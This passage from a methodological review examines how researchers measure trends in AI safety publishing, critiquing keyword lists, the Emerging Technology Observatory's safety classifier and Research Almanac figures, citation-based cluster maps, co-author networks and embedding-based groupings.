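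However, all 120 papers had already matched a keyword. Papers that the keywords miss never reach the model, so the second stage can improve precision but not recall. The printed safety list includes "human feedback", which matches any abstract that contains "reinforcement learning from human feedback", but it doesn't include "preference optimization" or "post-training". As researchers adopt those terms, the first stage could miss more papers on preference learning, and the filtered data would show a decline even if the research continued. It's unclear how serious this problem is, because the printed lists contain only 81 safety and 82 ethics terms, well short of the stated numbers.

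Roytburg and Miller use the keywords again to label the papers that pass both stages. Each paper's score is the number of its safety matches divided by all its matches. They label papers that score 1 as safety, those that score 0 as ethics, and the rest as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones, which they used to study collaboration between the two fields.

A paper that matches "reward hacking", "interpretability" and "transparency" would score 2/3 and count as mixed, even if it used "transparency" only to describe how a model works. The language model had assessed each paper's main topic, but the score depends on individual words, so a word with several meanings can still put a paper in the wrong group.

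### When a keyword count is the best choice

Keyword counts work best for distinctive terms. "Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" is a good example, since *Tülu 3* introduced the name in November 2024 and the phrase has few other uses. Counting the papers that use it shows how quickly researchers adopted the name, with little need to judge what each paper is about. The count misses similar work that researchers did earlier under other names.

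Keyword lists are also easy to update. A researcher who comes across "tool-call hacking" can add it to the list and search every earlier year again with little effort. A model trained on older papers may miss the new term, and retraining it takes more work. The same list applied to the same texts will always give the same result, whereas results from a method that uses a company's language model may be impossible to reproduce, because the company may change or withdraw the model. Others can reproduce a keyword count only if researchers publish the complete list, the fields they searched and the date of the search.

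Plotting each term separately, as well as all of them combined, can reveal when a topic has changed names, as one term falls while another rises. Reading samples of papers from several years is a stronger check. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) tested its list of AI terms on 100 randomly chosen matches and judged 17 to be false, for a precision of about 0.83. It also looked for missed papers and estimated recall at about 0.87. With samples of 100, each figure is uncertain by roughly seven percentage points, so a small change in a topic's measured share may come from the keywords rather than a change in the research.

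## Counting papers with a trained classifier at the Emerging Technology Observatory

The Emerging Technology Observatory uses a trained classifier to identify AI safety papers because keyword searches are brittle, according to *New features*, its 2024 post about its research tools. The classifier learns from examples which words tend to appear in papers on the topic, so it can select a paper that contains none of the obvious terms.

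The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre. It publishes its AI safety figures in the Research Almanac, a dashboard of trends in English-language research on emerging technologies. The articles the dashboard covers come from ETO's Merged Academic Corpus. ETO's *Introducing Research Almanac* announced the dashboard in May 2023, along with the safety classifier ETO had developed for it.

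### What ETO counts as AI safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory published its definition in June 2023. An article counts if its main subject is how to make AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with "minimal adverse side effects". A short impact assessment in a paper about something else isn't enough. ETO also lists topics that usually fall inside or outside the definition:

| Usually counted | Usually not counted |
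|---|---|
| Robustness, including to malicious inputs | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explaining how AI systems reach their outputs | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Specifying rewards and goals | Arguments about what "fairness" or "ethics" should mean |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas |
| Unwanted bias | Studies of AI research, including bibliometrics |
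| Monitoring and control | Using AI to make other fields safer, such as crime prevention |
| Testing systems where people use them | Indirect effects, such as AI destabilising governments |

Articles that rely on benchmark gains to show their value are less likely to qualify, as are articles on public policy. ETO's rule is to leave out articles whose subject is unclear.

ETO deliberately defined AI safety broadly to cover many views of what it is. It warns that its figures may not describe the research that people with a narrower interest have in mind. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people in the AI safety field had criticised the wider trend of extending the term beyond existential risks, while others had praised it.

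The definition includes only some of the topics in the supposed shift. Reward hacking fits under specifying rewards, and much of agent safety fits under monitoring, control or robustness. Preference learning fits under alignment with human intentions, although a paper that mainly reports better benchmark scores might not qualify. A paper that uses RLVR to improve a model's mathematics would normally be excluded because it reports a general gain in accuracy. ETO's safety count could therefore fall if researchers moved from preference learning to reasoning, but might not change if they moved to reward hacking.

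### Labelling the examples

ETO staff first collected articles that might be about AI safety, drawing on AI articles in the Merged Academic Corpus and on recent safety-related conferences, workshops and open-source repositories. According to the corpus's documentation, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them. Intercoder agreement, the rate at which two people choose the same label for the same paper, was 75%.

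Agreement of 75% is lower than it sounds, because two people would often agree by chance. If each marked 30% of articles as safety at random, they would both accept 9% of articles and both reject 49%, and so agree on 58%. Agreement of 75% would then correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4, compared with the 0.925 that Roytburg and Miller reported for their two checkers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since ETO's annotators were applying a very broad definition to articles that someone had already picked out as possible safety research.

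### Weak supervision

ETO wanted far more training examples than its staff could label by hand, so it used weak supervision, in which people write rules that label articles automatically and accept that some labels will be wrong. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for doing this. Each rule, called a labelling function, assigns a label or abstains. The system estimates how reliable each function is from how the functions agree and disagree, without using any correct labels, and combines their outputs into one label.

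For example, one function might vote "safety" when a title contains "adversarial examples", and another when the paper appeared at a fairness conference. A third might vote "not safety" when the abstract mentions predicting crime. A paper on crime prediction from that conference would get one vote each way, and the weak label would depend on which function had proved more reliable.

In a user study by Ratner and colleagues, subject experts built models 2.8 times as fast with this approach as with seven hours of hand labelling, and the models performed 45.5% better on average. On average, the system also came within 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

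ETO used a later platform, Snorkel Flow. Staff combined the 2,806 labelled articles with 15,000 unlabelled ones on AI and split the total into development (15%), validation (15%) and training (70%) sets. They used the development set to write and test the labelling functions, and kept only those with a precision of at least 74% on that set. Snorkel Flow suggested some of the functions.

Of the 83 resulting labelling functions, 69 checked an article's title, abstract, venue or publication year for keywords, text patterns or time intervals. The other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. At least one function assigned a label to 99% of the articles in the development set, and each article received 5.3 labels on average. The functions assigned conflicting labels to 10.5% of articles.

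ETO then trained a logistic regression on the weak labels. This kind of model gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. It can learn to use words that no one wrote into a rule. If articles on adversarial examples often mention "perturbations", for instance, the model can treat that word as evidence.

The classifier is more flexible than a keyword list, but it still depends on keywords, because most of the labelling functions are keyword rules. The use of publication years is a more serious concern for anyone studying trends. If a function treated recent articles as more likely to be about safety, the model could have learned to associate newer vocabulary with safety. Some of the growth it measures would then come from its builders' expectations. ETO's documentation doesn't list the individual functions, so it's hard to tell how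 large this effect might be.

ETO counts an article as AI safety only if a separate classifier, trained on arXiv's subject categories, has already marked it as AI research. If that classifier found 90% of the relevant articles and the safety classifier found 80% of those, the combined recall would be 72%.

### Precision, recall and F1

On the validation set, the safety classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. ETO also gives the F1 score, whose formula is:

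F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ETO's classifier has an F1 score of 76.3%. F1 combines precision and recall, and it is low if either one is low. For example, a classifier with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports similar scores for some of CSET's other classifiers. F1 was 0.77 for cybersecurity, 0.79 for chip design and fabrication, and 0.93 for the development of large language models. Safety is therefore about as hard for a classifier to identify as cybersecurity, at least on CSET's samples.

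### Correcting the count

ETO counted about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. If the classifier's precision and recall were the same across the database as on the validation set, the true number would be:

45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 41,200

Multiplying by precision removes the false matches, and dividing by recall adds back the articles the classifier missed. The two errors nearly cancel, so the correction lowers the count by only 8%.

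If ETO divided the hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the validation set contained about 420 of them, perhaps 130 on safety. With samples of this size, the corrected total has a margin of error of roughly 12% either way, which is wide enough to include the original 45,000.

A larger problem is that precision depends on how common the topic is. Suppose that 30% of the validation articles were about safety. ETO doesn't give the proportion, but its scores point to a similar figure. It reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for safety articles and for all others. Together with the precision and recall, that average implies that about 31% of the articles were on safety. In AI research as a whole, safety is far rarer. The table applies the same recall and the same false-positive rate, 12.6% of non-safety articles, to both groups:

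| Per 1,000 articles | Validation set, 30% on safety | AI research, 2% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| On safety | 300 | 20 |
| On safety and selected | 239 | 16 |
| Not on safety | 700 | 980 |
| Not on safety but selected | 88 | 123 |
| Total selected | 327 | 139 |
| Precision | 73% | 11% |

At the false-positive rate measured on the validation set, the classifier would select about 14% of AI articles, and nearly nine out of ten selections would be wrong. It actually selected only about 2%, so its false-positive rate on ordinary AI research must be much lower. This makes sense because staff had chosen many of the labelled articles for their possible connection to safety. A paper on explaining medical diagnoses is easier to mistake for safety research than one on compressing video.

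So the correction to 41,200 has little support. It assumes a precision of 73.1% across the database, but ETO measured that figure on a set of articles that were much harder to classify and included a larger share about safety. Precision across the database could be higher or lower.

A better correction uses the false-positive rate directly. Elazar and Antoniak used this method, known as the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, to account for false positives when they estimated how many papers language models had written. The formula is:

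true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With ETO's validation figures, the formula gives a negative share of safety articles, which confirms that the 12.6% rate can't apply to the whole database. The table below shows what happens with lower rates, using a measured share of 2% and ETO's recall of 79.8%:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Precision | True share | Corrected number of articles |
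|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.5% | 56,400 |
| 0.5% | 76% | 1.9% | 42,600 |
| 1.0% | 51% | 1.3% | 28,600 |
| 1.5% | 26% | 0.6% | 14,400 |

A difference of one percentage point in the false-positive rate can change the answer threefold. The recall estimate may also be wrong, since safety papers from specialised workshops are probably easier to recognise than those scattered across other journals. ETO could remove most of the uncertainty about precision by reading a random sample of the articles the classifier selected. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

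A constant false-positive rate also makes a rare topic's growth look slower than it is. If the rate stayed at 1% while safety's true share doubled from 1% to 2%, the measured share would rise from 1.8% to 2.6%, an increase of only 44%, because the number of false matches would barely change.

### Three editions of the Almanac

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has released three sets of AI safety figures, each covering six years. *The state of global AI safety research* gave the first in April 2024, *Still a drop in the bucket* gave the second a year later, and *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced the third in 2026.

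| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 | About 56,000 (calculated) |
| Growth, first year to last | 315% | 312% | US 66%, China 365% |
| Share of all AI research | 2% | About 2% | About 3% (calculated) |
| Articles with a US author | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Articles with a Chinese author | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited articles with a US author | 58% | 44% | 30% |
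| Citations per article | 33 | 28 | US 48.1, China 35.5 |

The calculated figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO's) country tables. The 11,829 safety articles with US authors are 21% of the total and the 6,772 with Chinese authors are 12%, so the total must be close to 56,000. The same calculation with ETO's tables for all AI research gives about 1.84 million articles. The rise in safety's share from 2% to 3% may be smaller than it appears, because ETO rounds its figures. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, which would make safety's share in the first edition 2.5%.

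ETO's figure of 2% for safety's share of AI research is a six-year average, but the share almost doubled over that period. Between 2017 and 2022, safety research grew by 315% and AI research as a whole by 121%.

The later edition adds 2023 and drops 2017, so the increase from 30,000 to 45,000 articles is the difference between those two years' counts, plus any revisions to the years in between, rather than one year's growth. There probably were revisions. With steady growth, the first edition's figures imply about 2,200 articles in 2017 and 9,100 in 2022. Without revisions, a rise of 15,000 would require about 17,000 articles in 2023, but growth of 312% since 2018 would give only about 12,000. ETO adds records to earlier years as its sources supply them, which could account for much of the gap.

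### The falling US share

The share of AI safety articles with a US author appeared to fall from 40% to 21%. In October 2025, between the second and third editions, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) changed how it assigns authors to organisations and countries. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the new method added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, which reduced some publication counts. ETO also dropped the Web of Science database, which removed about 7% of its publications, spread fairly evenly across regions and fields.

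These changes can't explain the fall in the US share from 40% to 30%, because both figures predate them. The number of US articles rose between the first two editions, from about 12,000 to 13,500, but the number of all other articles rose faster, from 18,000 to 31,500. China's share stayed at 12% and Europe's went from 19% to 18%, so the growth in non-US articles must have come largely from other countries or from articles with no known country.

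ETO includes articles with no known country in its total, which lowers each country's share. In the third edition, the ten leading countries account for at most 57% of AI safety articles, compared with about 70% of AI research in general. Either safety research is more widely spread around the world or more of its records lack affiliations. If preprints often lack affiliations, a growing proportion of preprints would lower every country's share without any change in who does the research.

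The first step is doubtful for another reason. ETO wrote in its post on the second edition that US authors of top-cited articles had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones. But between its two posts, the US figure fell from 58% to 44%, while Europe's rose from 15% to 17%. ETO may have compared the new figures with a revised version of the old ones.

The fall from 30% to 21% is different because the number of US articles shrank, from about 13,500 to 11,829. This can't be a real decline in US output, since the new period replaced 2018 with 2024, and by ETO's own figures annual US output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The loss of Web of Science would reduce 13,500 to about 12,600. If US growth was steady, replacing 2018 with 2024 should then have added about 1,100 articles, for a total of 13,700, or 24% of all safety articles. The actual share is 21%, so the new affiliation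 data may explain about three of the nine percentage points. The other six would come from faster growth elsewhere or from articles without a known country.

Some of the fall in the US share of AI safety research, from 40% to 21%, is probably real. From 2019 to 2024, AI safety output grew by 365% in China, 139% in Germany and 1,481% in India, all much faster than in the United States. The US share of AI research generally also fell, from 18% in the first edition to 14% in the third. But that is a drop of about a fifth, compared with almost half for safety. Quoting the full safety drop as a loss of American leadership would mistake changes in the database for changes in research.

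### One category, ending in 2024

The Almanac has only one category for AI safety, so its total would stay the same if papers on RLHF fell by 1,000 and papers on reward hacking rose by 1,000. The 2026 update added pages on autonomy and adversarial machine learning, but neither separates these topics. The autonomy page would be a poor measure of safety research on language-model agents because it covers self-driving technology as well as multi-agent systems, and Robert Bosch, BMW and Honda are among the companies with the most papers in it.

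The latest figures also end too early to show much of the effect of reasoning models on safety research. They stop in December 2024, less than four months after the release of o1-preview and before the release of DeepSeek-R1, so most safety papers from 2024 were written before reasoning models could have influenced them. The most recent years in ETO's database are also still incomplete.

Adding later years would help only if the classifier could detect newer research. Its builders had written their rules by mid-2023, over a year before the name RLVR appeared, and ETO's log of major changes lists no later revision of the safety classifier. The classifier may still detect a paper on reward hacking under RLVR from older words such as "misspecification", but it is more likely to miss one that uses only new terms.

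For its newer topics, CSET has switched to prompting a general language model. Aiken and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify it from that summary. For research on developing language models, the method had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 1.0 on a random sample they had labelled by hand. It might also work better on new safety vocabulary, but ETO would have to apply it to every earlier year to keep the years comparable.

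Researchers can go beyond the Almanac's totals because CSET publishes its emerging-technology labels for individual papers in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. They could search the abstracts of papers labelled as AI safety for RLHF, reward hacking and agents, then calculate each topic's share of safety research by year. Those shares would still leave out any paper the classifier missed.

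## Grouping papers by citations, co-authors and wording

Keyword lists and trained classifiers can count only topics that someone has already defined. Researchers can also group papers by citations, shared authors or similar wording. This can reveal topics that nobody thought to list, but someone still has to decide what each group is about.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who names the groups |
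|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Reference lists | Research clusters, which are groups of papers joined by dense citation links | Researchers who read some of the papers, or a language model |
| Co-authors | Names of authors | A network of people who write together | Researchers, often using labels from another method |
| Wording | Titles and abstracts | Groups of similar papers, or of terms that occur together | Researchers who look at typical terms or papers |

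### How ETO builds the Map of Science

ETO maintains the Map of Science, which groups research from every field into clusters. The map launched in October 2021 and had over 85,000 clusters in December 2023, according to CSET's *Map of Science* (2023). Until late 2025, ETO based the clusters on citations alone. Some mixed unrelated subjects because one paper happened to cite another, according to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*. ETO now combines citations with the similarity of titles and abstracts, which produces nearly 92,000 clusters.

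ETO forms the clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which compares many ways of dividing the papers and keeps the one with the highest modularity. Modularity is high when far more links fall within clusters than expected by chance. Each paper belongs to one cluster. A language model then writes a title and summary for each cluster from its main fields, key phrases and the titles of ten central papers.

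ETO forms its clusters using only articles that are more than 1,000 days old and have enough citation links. It then adds every other article to the cluster it is most strongly connected to. ETO last rebuilt the clusters in December 2025, so no article published after about March 2023 helped form them. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview 18 months after that cutoff. A 2025 paper on reward hacking in reasoning models therefore has to join a cluster formed from earlier research, even if it belongs to a new topic. ETO also dissolves any cluster with fewer than 50 articles, so a small topic can't have its own cluster.

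### CSET's 2022 brief on AI safety

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used an early version of the map to find research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, an AI system learns what its objective should be, instead of having developers specify it directly. The term covers preference learning and methods in which a robot works out a goal by watching people.

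They narrowed down the map in four steps:

1. They drew up keywords for each area from three overviews of AI safety. The nine terms for reward learning included "human feedback", "wireheading" and "specification gaming", but not "reward hacking".
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read the titles of 20–30 prominent papers from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to focus on safety.
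4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers were relevant. Eight remained, with 15,197 papers.

The 5% threshold is low on purpose. If a few papers in a cluster use a keyword, the rest may address the same problem in other words, and researchers can find them through citations.

| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
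|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned data and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying models | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
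| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring rewards, human feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

All three reward learning clusters were part of research on human-robot interaction. Toner and Acharya thought this made sense, because reward learning mostly uses reinforcement learning, and robotics had used it more than any other field. Much of the work aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users rather than to solve a safety problem. The three most cited publications were from 2000, 2004 and 2009. Anyone using these clusters to follow preference learning would therefore have been following a branch of robotics just before RLHF became the standard way to train chatbots.

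The choice of clusters also depended on whether to count learning from demonstrations, in which a robot watches a task and tries to copy it. Toner and Acharya were unsure but included it, even though much of this work did little to develop better reward functions. Most papers in the largest reward learning cluster were about demonstrations, and the cluster would probably have failed the 40% test if they hadn't been counted.

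The brief gives two figures for the second reward learning cluster, 81% in a table in the main text and 56% in a table in the appendix. The gap is larger than the stated margin of error of ten percentage points can explain. The cluster passes the 40% test either way, but it contains about 1,100 relevant papers by the first figure and 760 by the second.

Selecting whole clusters also misses relevant papers in the clusters that aren't selected. The five clusters that failed the last step were all candidates for interpretability, and 12% to 28% of their papers were relevant. The final count therefore excludes about 530 relevant papers from these clusters. Toner and Acharya expected to miss reward learning papers too, because some were probably in clusters on ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

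*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper that listed reward hacking among five research problems, was also outside the eight clusters. It was in a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, where the most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. That cluster failed the second step because fewer than half of its papers were about AI. Toner and Acharya described it separately as a bonus cluster.

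They compared the 15,197 papers with the more than 1.9 million papers in all clusters that were mostly about AI, and suggested that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. ETO later used a classifier to estimate the share at about 2%, with a broader definition of safety and a different period.

CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, so the brief's clusters no longer existed when it appeared in February 2022. Toner and Acharya could only list the most similar new cluster for each old one.

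### Eighteen clusters on trustworthy AI

In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) searched the rebuilt map for research on trustworthy AI. They started with 13 terms from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including "safety", "robustness", "privacy" and "fairness". These terms matched 322,209 papers from 2010 to 2021, or 14% of all AI papers. They then found 18 clusters in which at least 25% of the papers contained one of the terms.

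Four of the 18 were successors of clusters in the 2022 brief: all three on robustness and one of the two on interpretability. None of the successors to the reward learning clusters qualified. The list of terms has none that refer to rewards, preferences or human feedback, so a cluster on these subjects could qualify only if its papers used other terms from the list.

Another of the 18 clusters changed substantially in the rebuild. Toner and Acharya had rejected it because it mixed interpretability with negotiation and English classes, and they estimated that only 15% of its papers were relevant. Toney and Probasco found that its closest successor was a cluster on explainable reinforcement learning, with trustworthy-AI terms in 34% of its papers.

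Grouping papers by citations helped Toney and Probasco separate the different meanings of a word. Their earlier searches for "safety" had found AI papers about bicycle helmets and face masks. In the one cluster where "safety" was the most common term, the most cited papers were about testing and securing neural networks. But this approach works only for topics with a cluster of their own. AI papers that mentioned "reliability" were spread over 15,103 clusters, compared with 958 for "fairness". Work on reward hacking could be just as hard to track if it's scattered among clusters on reinforcement learning, language models and robotics.

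ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 articles from the latest five years in the 18 clusters and noted that ETO's AI safety classifier had found a similar number, about 30,000. However, the two methods count partly different papers, because the clusters include federated learning and differential privacy, which are ways of protecting personal data, while ETO's definition of AI safety leaves out most work on privacy.

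### Roytburg and Miller's network of authors

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to test whether AI safety and AI ethics are separate communities. Their network links people who have written a paper together. It has 4,564 authors, because they left out the 78% who had only one paper in their filtered set. They assigned each author to a community by the keywords in that author's papers, not by these links: 27% had only safety keywords, 22% only ethics keywords and 51% a mixture.

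They report that 83.1% of links join two authors from the same community, a measure known as homophily. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% join two safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors is 68.2%. The overall figure is higher because a link between the communities counts in both communities' percentages but only once in the total. The three figures imply that about 47 of every 100 links join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each.

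Those numbers add up to 100 without any links to mixed authors, who make up half the network, so Roytburg and Miller appear to have either excluded mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each of them to one side. If they excluded mixed authors, the 83.1% leaves out the people most likely to work across the divide and makes the communities look more separate than they are.

They compared their results with two kinds of random network, one with the same links but with labels shuffled among the authors, and one with the links rewired but each author's number of links unchanged. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either. Some of this difference is built into the method, because an author's label and links come from the same papers. A safety paper with ten authors creates 45 links and also makes all ten people more likely to get the safety label. Shuffling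 the labels breaks this connection, so the test can't separate its effect from a real preference for working within one community.

The study's abstract also states that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results measure authors instead of papers. They give the percentage of shortest paths between safety and ethics authors that pass through the best-connected people:

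| | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The differences are statistically significant, but almost as many of the paths pass through the top 5% of authors when the labels are random. Most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would put them on many of the paths between any two groups in the network.

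The evidence on distance is also mixed. Five links or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs with two ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers are easier to connect to safety researchers than to one another.

The network can't show how either community responded to reasoning models, because it lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. It also has no separate labels for preference learning, reward hacking or agent safety. With such labels, a co-author network could show whether the same people moved from one topic to another or new people arrived, which a count of papers can't show.

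### Word weights and term maps

The simplest way to compare wording is to count words. Raw counts favour words that appear in almost every paper, so researchers often give more weight to distinctive ones. A common form of this weighting, known as tf-idf, is:

weight = uses in the paper × log(number of papers ÷ number of papers containing the word)

In a set of 383 papers, a word that appears in all of them has a weight of zero, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Each use of a word that appears in only ten papers has a weight of about 3.6, using natural logarithms.

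Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used this weighting to draw a word cloud of the 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They also made a map of terms with VOSviewer, a program for visualising research literature. The map links two terms when they occur in the same title or abstract. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included only terms that occurred at least ten times and passed a relevance filter, and they found four groups:

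- human and social concerns, such as trust and accountability, which formed the largest group
- safe reinforcement learning, including the control of agents in uncertain surroundings
- supervised learning, mainly classification that tolerates noise and outliers
- adversarial attacks and defences

They see these groups as evidence that AI safety extends traditional safety engineering. But their search terms influenced this result, since a search for words beginning with "robust" was bound to return many papers on noise and attacks.

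The map has no separate group for preference learning or reward hacking, although the collection included papers on both. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by hand, they put a well-known paper on training language models with human feedback under "lack of control enforcement". They mentioned wireheading both there and under "undesirable behavior". The map is also unsuitable for counting papers, because its four groups consist of terms and one paper can contain terms from all of them.

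*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) used word weights to group the papers themselves. Its corpus has 497 alignment papers, which the study divides into 206 technical ones and 291 that also address social questions. It calculated tf-idf weights for up to 4,000 words and two-word phrases, then applied non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates a large table of papers and words by multiplying two smaller tables:

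X ≈ W × H

X contains the weight of each word in each paper. W shows how strongly each paper belongs to each topic, and H shows which words are typical of each topic. The researchers chose the number of topics in advance and assigned each paper to its strongest one. A paper that scores 0.41 for preference learning and 0.39 for reward hacking would count only as preference learning. They also fixed the random starting point so that anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same groups, but this doesn't show whether another starting point would give different ones.

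### The 2022 clustering of alignment writing

Word weights treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as unrelated phrases. Embeddings can avoid this problem because an embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists even when their words differ.

Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, used embeddings to group arXiv papers and posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. The SPECTER model converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers. They then applied k-means, which divides the texts into k groups so as to make this total as small as possible:

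total = sum of (distance from each text to the centre of its group)²

The total normally shrinks as k grows, and it reaches zero when every text has its own group. Researchers therefore often look for an "elbow", the point after which extra groups bring little improvement. Kirchner and colleagues found it at five groups. They named the groups by skimming some of the articles and considering what the most prolific authors usually wrote about:

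| Group | Subject |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| AI governance | Political, economic and ethical questions |
| Value alignment | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them |

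These groups reflect the field before ChatGPT. Language models were classed as tools, and agents were a separate subject, whereas much of today's agent safety research is about language models acting as agents. A paper on RLHF for language models could have fit either tool alignment or value alignment.

Groups based on wording can also partly reflect the period or website the texts came from. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that formatting differences between arXiv papers and forum posts could bias the embeddings, and most writing on alignment foundations came from the forum. On their two-dimensional map, older and newer texts tended to lie in different areas.

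The number of arXiv papers in their data also seemed to fall after 2020, but only because many of the papers came from reading lists compiled in 2020 or earlier. To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and applied it to arXiv's Artificial Intelligence category. Once these papers were added, the data showed rapid growth instead of a decline.

The new papers filled some of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment. Kirchner and colleagues redrew the map and found that the original groups still occupied distinct areas. They did not run k-means again, and one of them acknowledged in the comments that doing so might change the groups slightly.

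Other methods don't require the number of groups to be fixed in advance. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on AI bias, used HDBSCAN, which finds areas where papers lie close together. It first reduced the papers' embeddings to two dimensions, on the grounds that distances lose meaning in hundreds of dimensions. It also repeated the analysis with different settings for the two-dimensional map, to check that the groups didn't depend on them. Kirchner and colleagues instead grouped papers using all 768 dimensions of their embeddings.

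### Why the borders of clusters move

A cluster map can show that a topic exists, but it is a poor basis for year-to-year counts. ETO warns that its clusters are a snapshot and that users can't track them historically. If rebuilding the map moved 200 papers on reward hacking out of a 1,000-paper cluster on preference learning, preference learning would seem to shrink by 20%, even though nobody's research had changed.

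Changes elsewhere in the literature can also move a border. The modularity that the Leiden algorithm tries to maximise has this general form:

modularity = sum over clusters of [L ÷ m − γ × (d ÷ 2m)²]

L is the number of links within a cluster, m is the number in the whole network, and d is the sum of the link counts of the cluster's papers. The researchers choose the resolution, γ, and a higher value favours smaller clusters. Merging two clusters raises the modularity if the number of links between them exceeds γ × d₁ × d₂ ÷ 2m.

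Suppose d is 200 for the papers on reward hacking and 300 for those on preference learning, and five of the network's 10,000 links connect the two groups. When γ is 1, the threshold is three links, so the groups merge. When γ is 2, the threshold is six, so they stay separate. If the rest of the network then grows until there are 20,000 links in total, the threshold at γ = 2 drops to three and the groups merge, even though their own papers and citations haven't changed.

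There is no single correct resolution. *Clustering scientific publications* (2025) adjusted the resolution until the result seemed more meaningful, and settled on a value that produced 30 clusters. Two were much larger than the other 28, which had between 8 and 166 papers each.

*Clustering scientific publications based on citation relations* (2015) points out that many methods include random steps, so running them twice on the same papers can give different results. ETO reduces this problem by ignoring links that make the clusters vary from run to run. This makes each edition of the map more stable, but not comparable with the next. Toney and Probasco wrote in July 2023 that the map had more than 120,000 clusters, but by December it had just over 85,000. After the 2025 rebuild, ETO told users to treat the clusters as entirely new.

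Even whole journals can change groups from one year to the next. *Generating Clustered Journal Maps* (2016) applied almost identical procedures to journal citations from 2014 and 2015 and got nine clusters for the first year and ten for the second. The clusters were reproducible within each year but, according to the study, too unreliable for comparisons between years.

Broad groups are more stable than narrow ones. When the data company Clarivate rebuilt its citation clusters in 2023, between 89.4% and 97.9% of documents stayed in the same top-level topic, according to its *Citation Topics*. But top-level topics such as clinical and life sciences are too broad to track research on reward hacking.

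Changes in writing style can also distort groups based on wording. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that papers on AI safety had become more similar to the average paper on AI ethics. The two fields may be converging, but the study notes that AI writing tools could also be making scientific prose more uniform.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by clustering papers from all years together, then counting each group's papers by year. This keeps the groups the same from year to year, but adding another year means either rebuilding them or forcing new papers into the old groups. It is more practical to use clusters to find unfamiliar terms and overlooked papers, then write a fixed definition of the topic and apply it to every year.

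Researchers can also use clusters to check keyword counts. In Toney and Probasco's cluster on adversarial attacks, the share of papers using a trustworthy-AI term rose from 25% to 57% between about 2017 and 2021, so a keyword count would have overstated the cluster's growth.

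## Labelling whole conferences with a language model

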